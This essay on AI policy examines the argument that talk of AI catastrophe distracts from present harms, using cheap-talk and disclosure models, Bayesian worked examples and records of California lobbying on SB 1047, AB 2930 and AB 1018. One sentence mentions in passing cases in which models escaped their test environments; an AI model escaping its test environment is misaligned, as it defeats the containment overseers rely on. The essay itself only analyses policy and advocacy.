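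In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial that used a fictitious antipsychotic drug, learning that industry had paid for the research did not change how reliable or relevant Dutch psychiatrists found it, although they read it more critically when it reported a positive result. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the study less credible, while those who received visits from drug representatives, or money from drug companies, found it more credible. However, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) found that American internists were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial.

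The doctors could read a summary of the research, while Barnes's participants had only the scientist's word. An accusation is also more pointed than a routine funding statement. A legislator may therefore make both mistakes about one company. She might take its written submission at face value, although the company's name is at the top, and then drop the whole argument when a newspaper reports the company's motive, which she could have inferred from the name.

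### When talk costs nothing

The ratios of 3 and 1 in the senator's case were assumptions. Economists have tried to use a speaker's motives to work out how much the speaker's words can convey. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of what is now called cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener cannot verify. In the model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

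Cheap talk can work perfectly when the speaker and listener want the same thing. In their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe the philosopher David Lewis's example of the sexton of Old North Church, who used lanterns to tell Paul Revere whether the British were coming by land or by sea. The sexton had no reason to mislead Revere, because both wanted the right warning to go out.

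Sobel and Crawford considered a speaker who wants the listener to go somewhat further than she would if she knew the truth. The speaker would exaggerate if she believed every exact figure, so she can't rely on exact figures. Sobel and Crawford proved that the speaker can still tell her roughly what is true by reporting which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a legislator has to divide an enforcement budget between present harms and catastrophic risk. The right share for present harms is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An AI company knows the right share and always wants the legislator to choose a share 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the share chosen and the share it wants. In the most informative arrangement that can last, the company says "low" when the right share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislator then picks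 the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

When the right share is exactly 0.3, the company would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each of the legislator's two answers, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Below that point it prefers her answer to "low", and above it her answer to "high", so it has no reason to lie. From "Focus on present harms", the legislator then learns only that the right share is above 0.3. If the company wanted at least 0.25 more than the right share, she would learn nothing from its message and should choose 0.5 whatever it said.

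Sobel and Crawford conclude that, in general, communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a speaker whose interests are exactly opposed to the listener's might as well babble. A company that wants every frontier rule defeated, whatever the facts, is also uninformative about whether to pass one, so its argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 even if it agrees with legislators about much else.

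The model fits the distraction argument poorly in some ways, because it assumes the speaker privately knows the answer. An AI company knows a great deal about its own models and lobbying, but it has no special knowledge of whether newspapers drop stories about welfare software to make room for ones about extinction, so even a perfectly honest company would have little to reveal about such displacement.

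The listener in the model also knows how biased the speaker is, but a legislator often doesn't. She may not be able to tell whether a start-up fears a slowdown because it would lose money or because it agrees with Sara Hooker that large companies would control the pace.

Companies also address several audiences at once. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which one speaker has two listeners. In some versions, a speaker who would mislead either listener in private is truthful in public, because a lie that helped with one would do damage with the other. At a public hearing, for example, a company would find it hard to tell legislators that dangerous AI is far off and investors that very powerful AI is close. But in other versions, a speaker who would be honest with one listener in private stops being informative when the other can hear.

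Finally, people in laboratory versions of these games often convey more information than the theory predicts. In their survey, Blume and colleagues call this over-communication and report it as a persistent theme of experiments with one speaker and one listener. This is a reason not to treat everything a company says as noise, but not a strong one. The stakes in such games can be tiny, while lobbyists have far more to gain and more practice. In one of the surveyed experiments, a successful round earned a player a 70 per cent chance of winning a dollar.

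### True statements and missing ones

Companies are limited in what they can tell legislators, because reporters and opponents check facts and some false statements have legal consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie without penalty, to models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Much lobbying is probably closer to the second end.

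Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece, but he can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because of laws on truth in advertising. His commission rises with his sales. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, she should assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

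A salesman with an excellent product will show all his data. Buyers will then infer that a silent salesman's product is less than excellent, so the salesman with the next best product does better by showing his data too. The same reasoning applies to each lesser product in turn, until only the salesman with the worst product has nothing to gain by showing his data.

A legislator can use the same reasoning on a company that asks her to put present harms first. She can ask for its position on every pending bill about biased hiring, deepfakes and chatbots for children. A company that supports the bills would lose almost nothing by saying so, so if it declines to answer, she has some reason to assume that it opposes them.

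However, a legislator has to know what to ask about. Unlike Milgrom's buyer, who can detect a missing piece of data, she may not know that a company has lobbied against a bill through a trade association. A company can also be silent for innocent reasons, such as not having read the bill or doing no business that it would affect. The more common such reasons are, the less she should infer from silence.

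Calling more witnesses does not always help, either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing information costs money, interested speakers can reveal less because others are also speaking, and adding speakers can leave a listener worse off. When concealing or falsifying information costs money instead, one speaker's openness can encourage others to be open. A penalty for hiding lobbying positions may therefore help the legislator more than hearing from five more companies.

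Milgrom's buyer always wonders what information is missing. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, show how people who don't wonder this can be misled. They were thinking of the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research.

In their computer model, a community of scientists compares two treatments. The old one works 50 per cent of the time, and the new one works slightly more often, say 55 per cent, though nobody knows this at first. The scientists run trials, share results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who run no trials, begin by giving the new treatment a 25 per cent chance, on average, of being better. They listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who collects the scientists'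 real results and passes on only those that favour the old treatment.

Chance alone produces misleading results that a propagandist can cite, especially when trials are small. If a new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of trials with ten patients will show more failures than successes. The figure falls to about 13 per cent with 100 patients and to less than one in a thousand with 1,000.

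Over a wide range of settings, the scientists became nearly certain that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse. No one had fabricated anything or done bad research. Weatherall and colleagues write a policymaker's average belief in the new treatment in the next round as

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

where B(t) is the belief now, Y_P is the propagandist's effect, always below 1, and Y_S is the scientists' effect, always above 1. If the product of the two effects is below 1, belief in the better treatment falls round after round, and a long scientific debate makes things worse. If it is above 1, the propagandist only slows the policymakers down.

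Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when trials were larger. Adding scientists to the community often didn't help, because a policymaker with time for only a few heard from no more of them than before, while the propagandist had more stray results to choose from.

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, some results reached a policymaker twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist, and she counted them both times. The senator made the same mistake when she went to 90 per cent. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this double counting on purpose, because repetition does influence people. When they removed it, the propagandist grew weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

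In another version of the model, the propagandist ran its own trials and published only those that favoured the old treatment. This was often less effective than passing on the scientists' results, and it worked best when each trial was as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed. A single trial of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment, leaving nothing to publish. Policymakers were also slower to accept the better treatment when a journalist with no wish to mislead anyone shared one result for each side every round.

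A company could similarly use the distraction argument by sending a legislator accurate reports of wrongful arrests and lists of failed predictions about AI, while leaving out the cases in which models escaped their test environments. She could check every item, find them all true and still come away with a badly skewed picture. A sample that the company did not choose would help her.

The tobacco model also differs from the AI debate. Its propagandist always promotes a falsehood, whereas a company may select evidence for a conclusion that is true. The model's scientists keep running comparable trials until they agree, but only a few studies measure displacement, and no trial can settle how to rank extinction against discrimination. The model's policymakers never adjust for who selected the results. Most legislators are probably more suspicious than that, though less suspicious than Milgrom's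 buyer.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In these models, interested speakers act alone, but both researchers and companies support the distraction argument. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave this kind of alliance its usual name in 1983, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He had reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s and expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones. To his surprise, some industry representatives feared he would succeed.

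He explained this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

Yandle returned to the idea in 1999, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and argued that lasting social regulation needs Baptists to justify it publicly and bootleggers to supply money and political help. His examples include restrictions on logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and drove up the price of wood. The owls got their protection, and the company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 per cent more than a year earlier.

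He also observed that bootleggers support the details of a rule but not the principle behind it. They liked the ban on Sunday sales but would never have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, though some Baptists might have. A company makes the same distinction when it argues for dropping a frontier rule because present harms matter more, and then opposes rules on present harms.

Yandle was explaining why people demand regulation, while companies that use the distraction argument usually want less of it. But *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with experience in government, extends his idea to a period of deregulation and finds that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically between administrations.

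A more important difference is timing. When liquor stores close on Sunday, the Baptists get what they wanted and the bootleggers get customers that same day. When a frontier rule fails, the company gets what it wants at once, but researchers who study discrimination gain nothing unless legislators later pass a rule on discrimination. By then, the company no longer needs the researchers' support.

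People also use Yandle's idea to attack frontier rules. They cast the large AI companies that endorse guardrails as the bootleggers, because rules would burden their smaller rivals, and sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists. Neil Chilson's comparison with AT&T is an argument of this kind. Yandle wrote that once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere, which is a good reason not to use the theory to decide who is right. Finding a bootlegger in a coalition is a reason to check which parts of the Baptists' programme the bootlegger will help to pass, but it doesn't show whether the Baptists are wrong about drink.

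### What a company's choice of argument reveals

A company that dislikes all regulation may ignore whether displacement is real but pay close attention to what will happen after a frontier rule fails. It knows its own lobbying plans and has a fair idea whether legislators will go on to pass binding rules on present harms. If it expects them to, the distraction argument is risky, because the company may only exchange one rule for another. The argument is safe to use if the company expects to block those rules as well.

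Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company would use the argument with probability 0.3 if binding present-harm rules would follow and 0.9 if they would not. The senator starts with a 50 per cent belief in transfer, the assumption that less effort on catastrophic risk will bring more protection against present harms. In 100 situations like hers, transfer would happen in 50, and the company would use the argument in 15 of those. It would also use the argument in 45 of the other 50. Transfer would therefore happen in 15 of the 60 situations where the company uses the argument, so hearing the company make it should lower her belief in transfer to 25 per cent.

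The company's silence would also be informative. The company would stay silent in 40 of the 100 situations, and transfer would happen in 35 of those, so silence should raise her belief in transfer to 87.5 per cent.

The listener is not committing the genetic fallacy here, because the company's choice depends on what she wants to know. The same statement can have a likelihood ratio of 1 for displacement, the claim that talk of extinction displaces concern for present harms, and one-third for transfer, the claim that dropping the frontier rule will help. Her belief in displacement stays at 75 per cent, while her belief in transfer falls by half.

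The size of the fall depends on what kind of company is speaking, as these further invented cases show.

| Company | Uses the argument if rules would follow | Uses it if they would not | Belief in transfer, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes all regulation and plans ahead | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Dislikes all regulation but thinks only about the current bill | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Dislikes only frontier rules | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
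| Would profit from present-harm rules | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

A company in the last row might sell software that tests hiring systems for bias. It too would be using the argument out of self-interest, but hearing the argument from that company should make the senator more confident that protection will follow.

She also has to avoid counting the same information twice. If two companies that dislike all regulation judged their prospects separately and both use the argument, her belief should fall to 10 per cent. If they belong to one trade association and share its plan, the second company's use of the argument adds no information, and her belief should stay at 25 per cent. If she can see how a company has lobbied on present-harm rules, she should rely mainly on that, because its public statements are only an indirect sign of its plans.

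None of this applies to researchers who make the argument because they want rules on discrimination. They have no reason to make it less often when those rules are likely to result.

### From belief to a vote

To see what this does to a decision, suppose that the ranking in the distraction argument is correct. On some common scale of benefit, again invented, a present-harm rule is worth 10 and a frontier rule is worth 4. The senator can secure the frontier rule or drop it. Dropping it loses 4 and raises the present-harm rule's chance of passing by an amount t. Her net gain from dropping it is

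10t − 4

Dropping the frontier rule gains 2 if t is 0.6 and loses 2 if t is 0.2, so she should drop it in the first case and keep it in the second. The break-even point is 0.4. The advice reverses even though the present-harm rule ranks higher in both cases, worth two and a half times as much as the frontier rule.

The company's choice of argument can be enough to reverse the senator's decision. In the simplest case, the present-harm rule is certain to pass if transfer holds and has no chance otherwise, so t is just her belief in transfer. At 50 per cent, dropping the frontier rule gains her 1 on average. Hearing the argument from a company that dislikes all regulation lowers her belief to 25 per cent, and dropping the rule then loses her 1.5 on average. She can change her mind and still believe everything the researchers told her about displacement and about which harms are worse.

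A defender of the distraction argument could reply that many frontier rules would fail anyway. If the senator's support adds only 0.1 to the rule's chance of passing, she loses 0.4 instead of 4 by withdrawing it, and she gains 1.6 even when t is 0.2. This is a fair point about hopeless bills, but it depends on a forecast that the bill's opponents have every reason to encourage, and a company that calls a bill hopeless is again an interested speaker.

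The value of t is zero if the two bills don't compete for votes, time or money. Dropping one then doesn't help the other, and the senator loses 4. The value is negative if the deal that ends the frontier rule also weakens protection against present harms, as the override of state AI laws in the White House framework could. If the deal reduced the present-harm rule's chance by 0.1, she would lose 5.

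She may be able to avoid guessing t by having the present-harm rule voted on first, then deciding about the frontier rule once she knows the result. A company that sincerely wants present harms to come first has little reason to object to that order. If the legislative calendar prevents this, she has to estimate t from what companies did when earlier bills on hiring, deepfakes or children's chatbots came to a vote.

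## Whether companies that say "focus on real harms" support rules on those harms

In March 2024 Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a trade association of technology companies, wrote to the California Senate to oppose SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In the letter, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), he said the association supports "thoughtful regulation that addresses specific harms" and objected that the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Four weeks later the association signed a joint letter against AB 2930, a California bill on one specific harm, discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan.

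Judging by the two letters, the association seems to apply the argument selectively. But a group can oppose one bill on discrimination and still want a different one, so it matters what the association objected to and what it would have accepted instead.

### Matching statements with positions

Testing whether a speaker applies the distraction argument selectively requires three facts: a dated statement that policy should address present harms, the speaker's position on a frontier rule, and their position on a present-harm rule. A speaker who opposes the frontier rule and supports the present-harm rule is applying the argument consistently. A speaker who opposes both is applying it selectively, unless there is a good reason to oppose that particular present-harm rule. The position on the present-harm rule matters most to a legislator, because giving up a frontier rule helps only if protection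 against present harms follows.

Opposing a bill contradicts a company's call to focus on "real harms" only if the bill addresses the harms the company meant. In June 2024 Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called safety concerns about AI "a complete distraction". Midha (2024) said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that legislators should go after malicious users, and he named deepfakes, misinformation and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their victim). Someone who means crimes by "real harms" can consistently support laws against criminals and oppose AB 2930, which would have regulated ordinary employers and lenders.

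That defence is weaker for O'Boyle. He complained that SB 1047 regulated developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications", and AB 2930 was a bill about applications. Midha also asked for regulation of "specific high-risk applications", which could well include hiring software, but he took no position on any present-harm bill. His firm gave money to a political group that opposes state AI rules, but that donation is not a position on AB 2930. His interview therefore fills only two of the three columns, and Nick Clegg's 2023 remarks for Meta fill only one.

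### Five groups and a governor

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2930, which would have required companies that made or used decision software to check it for discrimination before use and every year afterwards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2024). If they found a reasonable risk of discrimination, they could not have sold or used the software until they had reduced that risk. People would have had a right to know that software was being used to help make a decision about them, to get an explanation of the decision and to correct wrong data.

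Twenty-one organisations signed the joint letter, CCIA's *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter* (2024). They included Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), and the technology trade groups TechNet and CCIA (the Computer & Communications Industry Association). CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA also signed CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter opposing Bauer-Kahan's next attempt to regulate automated decision systems.

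CalChamber (2024) led a business coalition against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. TechNet and CCIA opposed another California frontier bill unless its author amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The table also includes Leading the Future, a political group that spends the AI industry's money on elections, its affiliate Build American AI, and, for comparison, Newsom.

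| Speaker | On present harms | On a frontier rule | On a present-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Supports regulation of "specific harms" (March 2024) | Opposed SB 1047 (March and August 2024) | Opposed AB 2930 as introduced (April 2024) |
| TechNet | Wants rules on decision software to focus on high-risk uses (2024, 2025) | Opposed a California frontier bill unless amended | Opposed AB 2930 (2024) and AB 1018 (2025) |
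| CCIA | The same | The same | The same |
| CalChamber | The same | Opposed SB 1047 (March 2024) | The same |
| Leading the Future and Build American AI | Leading the Future says it supports rules on child safety and privacy (2026) | Supports New York's final RAISE Act, but spent about $8 million against a sponsor of a stricter version | Build American AI opposes state rules and wants a federal framework that overrides them and adds some protections for children |
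| Governor Newsom | Objected that SB 1047 overlooked smaller, specialised models (2024) | Vetoed SB 1047 (2024) | Signed laws on deceptive AI election content (2024) |

Of the five groups, only Chamber of Progress used the distraction argument. TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber asked for a focus on "high-risk" uses, but they meant that a law on decision software should cover fewer kinds of software. They were not comparing discrimination with extinction. They may oppose both kinds of rule, but they did not misuse the distraction argument.

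A civil-society group that makes the argument and campaigns for present-harm rules would be a better comparison than Newsom. Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute and others supported AB 2930, but that doesn't show that they consider talk of catastrophe a distraction. Another supporter, Economic Security California Action, also sponsored the frontier bill that TechNet and CCIA wanted amended, so it evidently didn't think it had to choose between the two kinds of rule.

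### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, would run advertisements on legislation and push for federal rules instead of state ones. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reports that Build American AI began with a $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI".

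Leading the Future and Build American AI do not rely on the distraction argument. Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, defend light regulation mainly as a way to win the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future also says it supports rules to protect children and improve privacy, which Common Dreams contrasted with Build American AI's opposition to state rules. Build American AI wants Congress to adopt the national framework that the White House released in March 2026, which would override state AI laws.

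Whether the two positions conflict depends on what the framework would put in place of the state laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to require AI platforms likely to be used by minors to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asks Congress to confirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on using children's data to train models. Build American AI is therefore not asking Congress to leave children with no protection.

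The administration also asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and to let states keep enforcing their "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for AI companions is not generally applicable, so the override could remove it. Fourteen organisations, several concerned with children's safety online, warned in Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (April 2026) that the override would ban existing state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products. They were campaigning against Leading the Future and had reason to present the override at its worst. But the wording of the exception supports their concern, and a duty to adopt "features" could be much weaker than the laws it replaced.

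On frontier rules, Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future isn't against state laws, citing its support for New York's RAISE Act. The group supported the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. It also campaigned to keep Alex Bores, who had sponsored the act and pushed for the stricter version, out of Congress. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $8.2 million against him, 29 per cent of its $28.4 million total, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. A similar campaign for a child-safety bill would be good evidence that the group means what it says about children.

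Its spending is not consistent on safety, though. Hashim and Irwin note that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Bores lost his primary, but in November Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Election results can't show whether the group is sincere about child safety. But it still has more than $20 million unspent, and both parties expect to take up AI legislation in Congress, so it will have chances to support or oppose a child-safety bill.

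### Objections to the drafting

The signatories of the AB 2930 letter said they shared the bill's goal of preventing discrimination but objected to its methods. Some of their objections were reasonable. They warned that an emergency room might have to stop vital treatment to tell patients about the software that ranks them by urgency, and that the bill might cover a business that used a calendar program to check whether it could offer someone an appointment. They also called the bill's definition of discrimination, which included "unjustified differential treatment", too vague.

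If drafting was the real problem, better drafting should have softened the opposition. Bauer-Kahan replaced "unjustified differential treatment" with "unlawful discrimination" and exempted more small businesses. She also exempted all the companies' impact assessments from public disclosure, where the bill had previously protected only trade secrets.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee did not list Chamber of Progress or TechNet among the opponents of AB 2930 in July 2024. They may have dropped their opposition, or they may not have written to that committee. A business coalition still opposed the bill that June, according to CCIA's *Floor Alert CA AB 2930 Oppose* (2024). TechNet also opposed AB 1018 in 2025, but Chamber of Progress did not sign the joint letter on that bill.

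The case against Chamber of Progress rests on one letter about the first version of one bill. Scott Aikin's condition is that hypocrisy must be regular before a speaker loses authority, and one letter does not show that. TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber have a longer record of opposition, but they did not use the distraction argument.

That longer record gives mixed support to the drafting explanation. By August 2025 Bauer-Kahan had removed people's right to opt out of automated decisions from AB 1018, reduced the number of agencies that could enforce it and dropped most of the requirements for outside audits of the companies that use the software. CalChamber and its allies acknowledged several of these changes and then listed the "minimal changes" still necessary. They wanted her to:

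- exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer
- cover only software that fully replaces human decision-making
- delete the notices and the rights to correct data and to appeal
- delete the remaining outside audits
- give businesses at least 60 days to fix a violation before they face penalties

With all these changes, the bill would mostly have required larger companies to assess their own fully automated systems. It would not have covered software that ranks applicants for a recruiter. Amazon built a system to pick the best five out of 100 résumés. By 2015, the company had found that the system did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, because it had learned from a decade of résumés, mostly from men. If a recruiter had then chosen among the five, the narrower bill might not have covered the system.

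Supporting an alternative would be better evidence of good faith than listing objections. The coalition says that in 2024 it offered to sponsor a bill clarifying that discrimination by algorithm counts as discrimination under existing law. That counts in its favour, but by its own account existing law already covers this, so the bill would have given nobody a new protection.

TechNet's position on SB 1050, a bill about synthetic performers in advertising, fits the drafting explanation better. In June 2026, TechNet opposed the bill unless its author amended it (TechNet, 2026). TechNet shared the goal of preventing fake endorsements but objected to compulsory labels where the synthetic performer would not affect a reasonable customer's decision to buy. The bill's author could meet that objection with one amendment and see whether TechNet then changed its position.

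Some of AB 2930's opponents had no product to protect, which also makes it more plausible that the bill was badly drafted. ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, both civil-liberties organisations, appear on the same July 2024 list of opponents as Google and the bankers' associations. At least those two don't oppose protection against discrimination, so being on the list isn't enough to show that a group does.

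### The claim that existing law is enough

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Google opposed AB 2930, arguing that an illegal act is still illegal when done with AI. The coalition made the same point, calling anti-discrimination laws "rights-based and not technology-specific".

There is some evidence for this. The US government used the Fair Housing Act of 1968 against Meta over software that chose who saw housing advertisements partly by race and sex, and Meta settled. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to minors, modelling their suit on an earlier consumer-protection case against Meta.

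However, the coalition's own account of California law shows where the claim fails. Its AB 1018 letter explains that the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers how businesses treat their customers, usually requires proof of intentional discrimination, while California's employment law does not. Existing law may therefore be enough against a biased hiring tool but fail to protect a customer put at a disadvantage by software that no one intended to be biased. The coalition raised this point to argue that AB 1018 would change the law, but it also suggests that existing law left a gap.

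Even where the law covers a harm, an applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to sue. Companies that trust existing law should therefore welcome notices to applicants and more money for the officials who enforce it. But the coalition wanted to delete AB 1018's notices and make the attorney general the only enforcer, which would have excluded the state's Civil Rights Department and Labor Commissioner. A single enforcer would interpret the law more consistently, as the coalition says, but a group that relied on existing law could also have asked for a larger enforcement budget.

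Google went further than the coalition. It suggested adding clarifying language to existing civil-rights laws, and it accepted that those laws could penalize companies for failing to meet requirements on impact assessments, governance and transparency. A legislator could have turned these proposals into a bill with real duties and asked Google to support it.

The claim that existing law is enough can also be used against frontier rules. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz called the bill unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. If existing law is enough for both kinds of harm, the distraction argument is no use as a guide to new legislation, because legislators would have no new rules to move their effort to. The only thing left to increase would be enforcement.

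### One federal rule instead of fifty

CalChamber's coalition objected to SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government was already addressing AI safety appropriately. On AB 2930, the joint letter also pointed to California's 58 counties and 482 municipalities, any of which might write its own rules for impact assessments. A company that sells the same product everywhere has an honest reason to want a single rule, even a strict one.

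Someone with that reason should support a federal rule at least as protective as the state rules it replaces, and be willing to keep the state rules until the federal one takes effect. Hashim and Irwin, whose newsletter Transformer is openly critical of Leading the Future, say the group instead backed positions such as overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard. But Vlasto says he wants a "broad, national, consistent framework", and the White House proposal that Build American AI supports contains duties to protect children. It is unclear whether Leading the Future would accept strong duties in exchange for an override.

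Wanting a federal override isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. Brad Carson runs Public First Action, which spends against Leading the Future in elections and has resisted attempts to override state laws. Yet he told CNBC that overriding the states is "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington can produce a comprehensive federal approach. By contrast, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, said in the same report that overriding state laws would be the foundation of any AI legislation.

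Congress can also set a minimum standard that states remain free to exceed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that many in his party had recently backed a children's online safety bill with such a standard for privacy. If Leading the Future supported a bill like this, that would be strong evidence that it cares about children's safety, since the states would keep their own rules. Opposition would be weaker evidence that it does not, because a sincere supporter of uniform rules might object that a minimum leaves fifty different laws in place. The group could remove that doubt by publishing the duties it would accept in a single national law.

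### Records that changed in 2026

Positions taken two years ago may no longer hold. TechNet opposed SB 942 outright in June 2024, when the bill required developers to offer a public tool for detecting AI content and to watermark their models' output. Two years later, it took a milder, conditional position on SB 1050, though that is a different bill and requires less.

Some of Leading the Future's donors also had second thoughts. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving at all. Neither man was taking a position on any rule about present harms, and neither was Alexandr Wang when he departed from Clegg's message at Meta.

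Anthropic's record on frontier rules is more consistent. It supported the California frontier bill that TechNet and CCIA wanted amended, and it has given $40 million to Public First Action, according to Gage. But Anthropic warns of catastrophe, so the fair test is whether it also supports rules on present harms. On child safety, CNBC found that Public First Action and Leading the Future largely agree that some protection is necessary. However, Anthropic's funding of Public First Action does not mean it shares all of the group's positions.

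### Trade groups and chosen cases

The same caution applies to trade associations, which took most of the positions in the table. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* states that the association's corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article critical of the industry, also warns that members of a trade group do not necessarily share all its positions. A letter signed by an association therefore does not prove selective application by a member company. But a company can benefit from talking about real harms in its own name while leaving the association to oppose the bills. A legislator can ask the company whether it agrees with the association's letter.

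Critics also tend to choose which cases get studied. In September 2026 Johnston, a safety advocate, collected more than 10,000 posts by accounts attacking people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) found that many of the accounts had links to the industry, and that the accounts repeatedly claimed existing liability law can replace regulation. He picked the accounts because they had joined the backlash, so his collection can't show how many opponents of frontier rules sincerely want rules on present harms.

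A fairer sample would start with everyone who used the argument against a particular bill. In August 2024, Chamber of Progress and other groups asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" and preferred laws that hold bad actors responsible for misusing AI. Chamber of Progress named eight signatories, including itself. It is the only one of the eight that also signed the joint letter against AB 2930, and none of them signed the joint letter against AB 1018. The other seven may have opposed those bills separately or ignored them, so their absence does not prove they wanted protection against discrimination. But treating Chamber of Progress as typical of the eight means judging them by the one with the most damaging record.

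People outside the industry also used the argument against SB 1047. In a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. If Chamber of Progress applied the argument selectively, that is a reason not to count on its help with a bill on discrimination, but it isn't evidence that Lofgren was wrong about which risks legislators were neglecting.

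## Whether talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms

Zoe Lofgren could check her complaint about SB 1047 by reading the bill. It is harder to find out whether talk of extinction makes readers, legislators or donors do less about discrimination and fraud, because that depends on what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experimenter can make that comparison for newspaper readers by showing some of them different headlines. This is hard to do with a parliament or a foundation, so the evidence about them consists mostly of counts.

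### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through the research platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

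Each study had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

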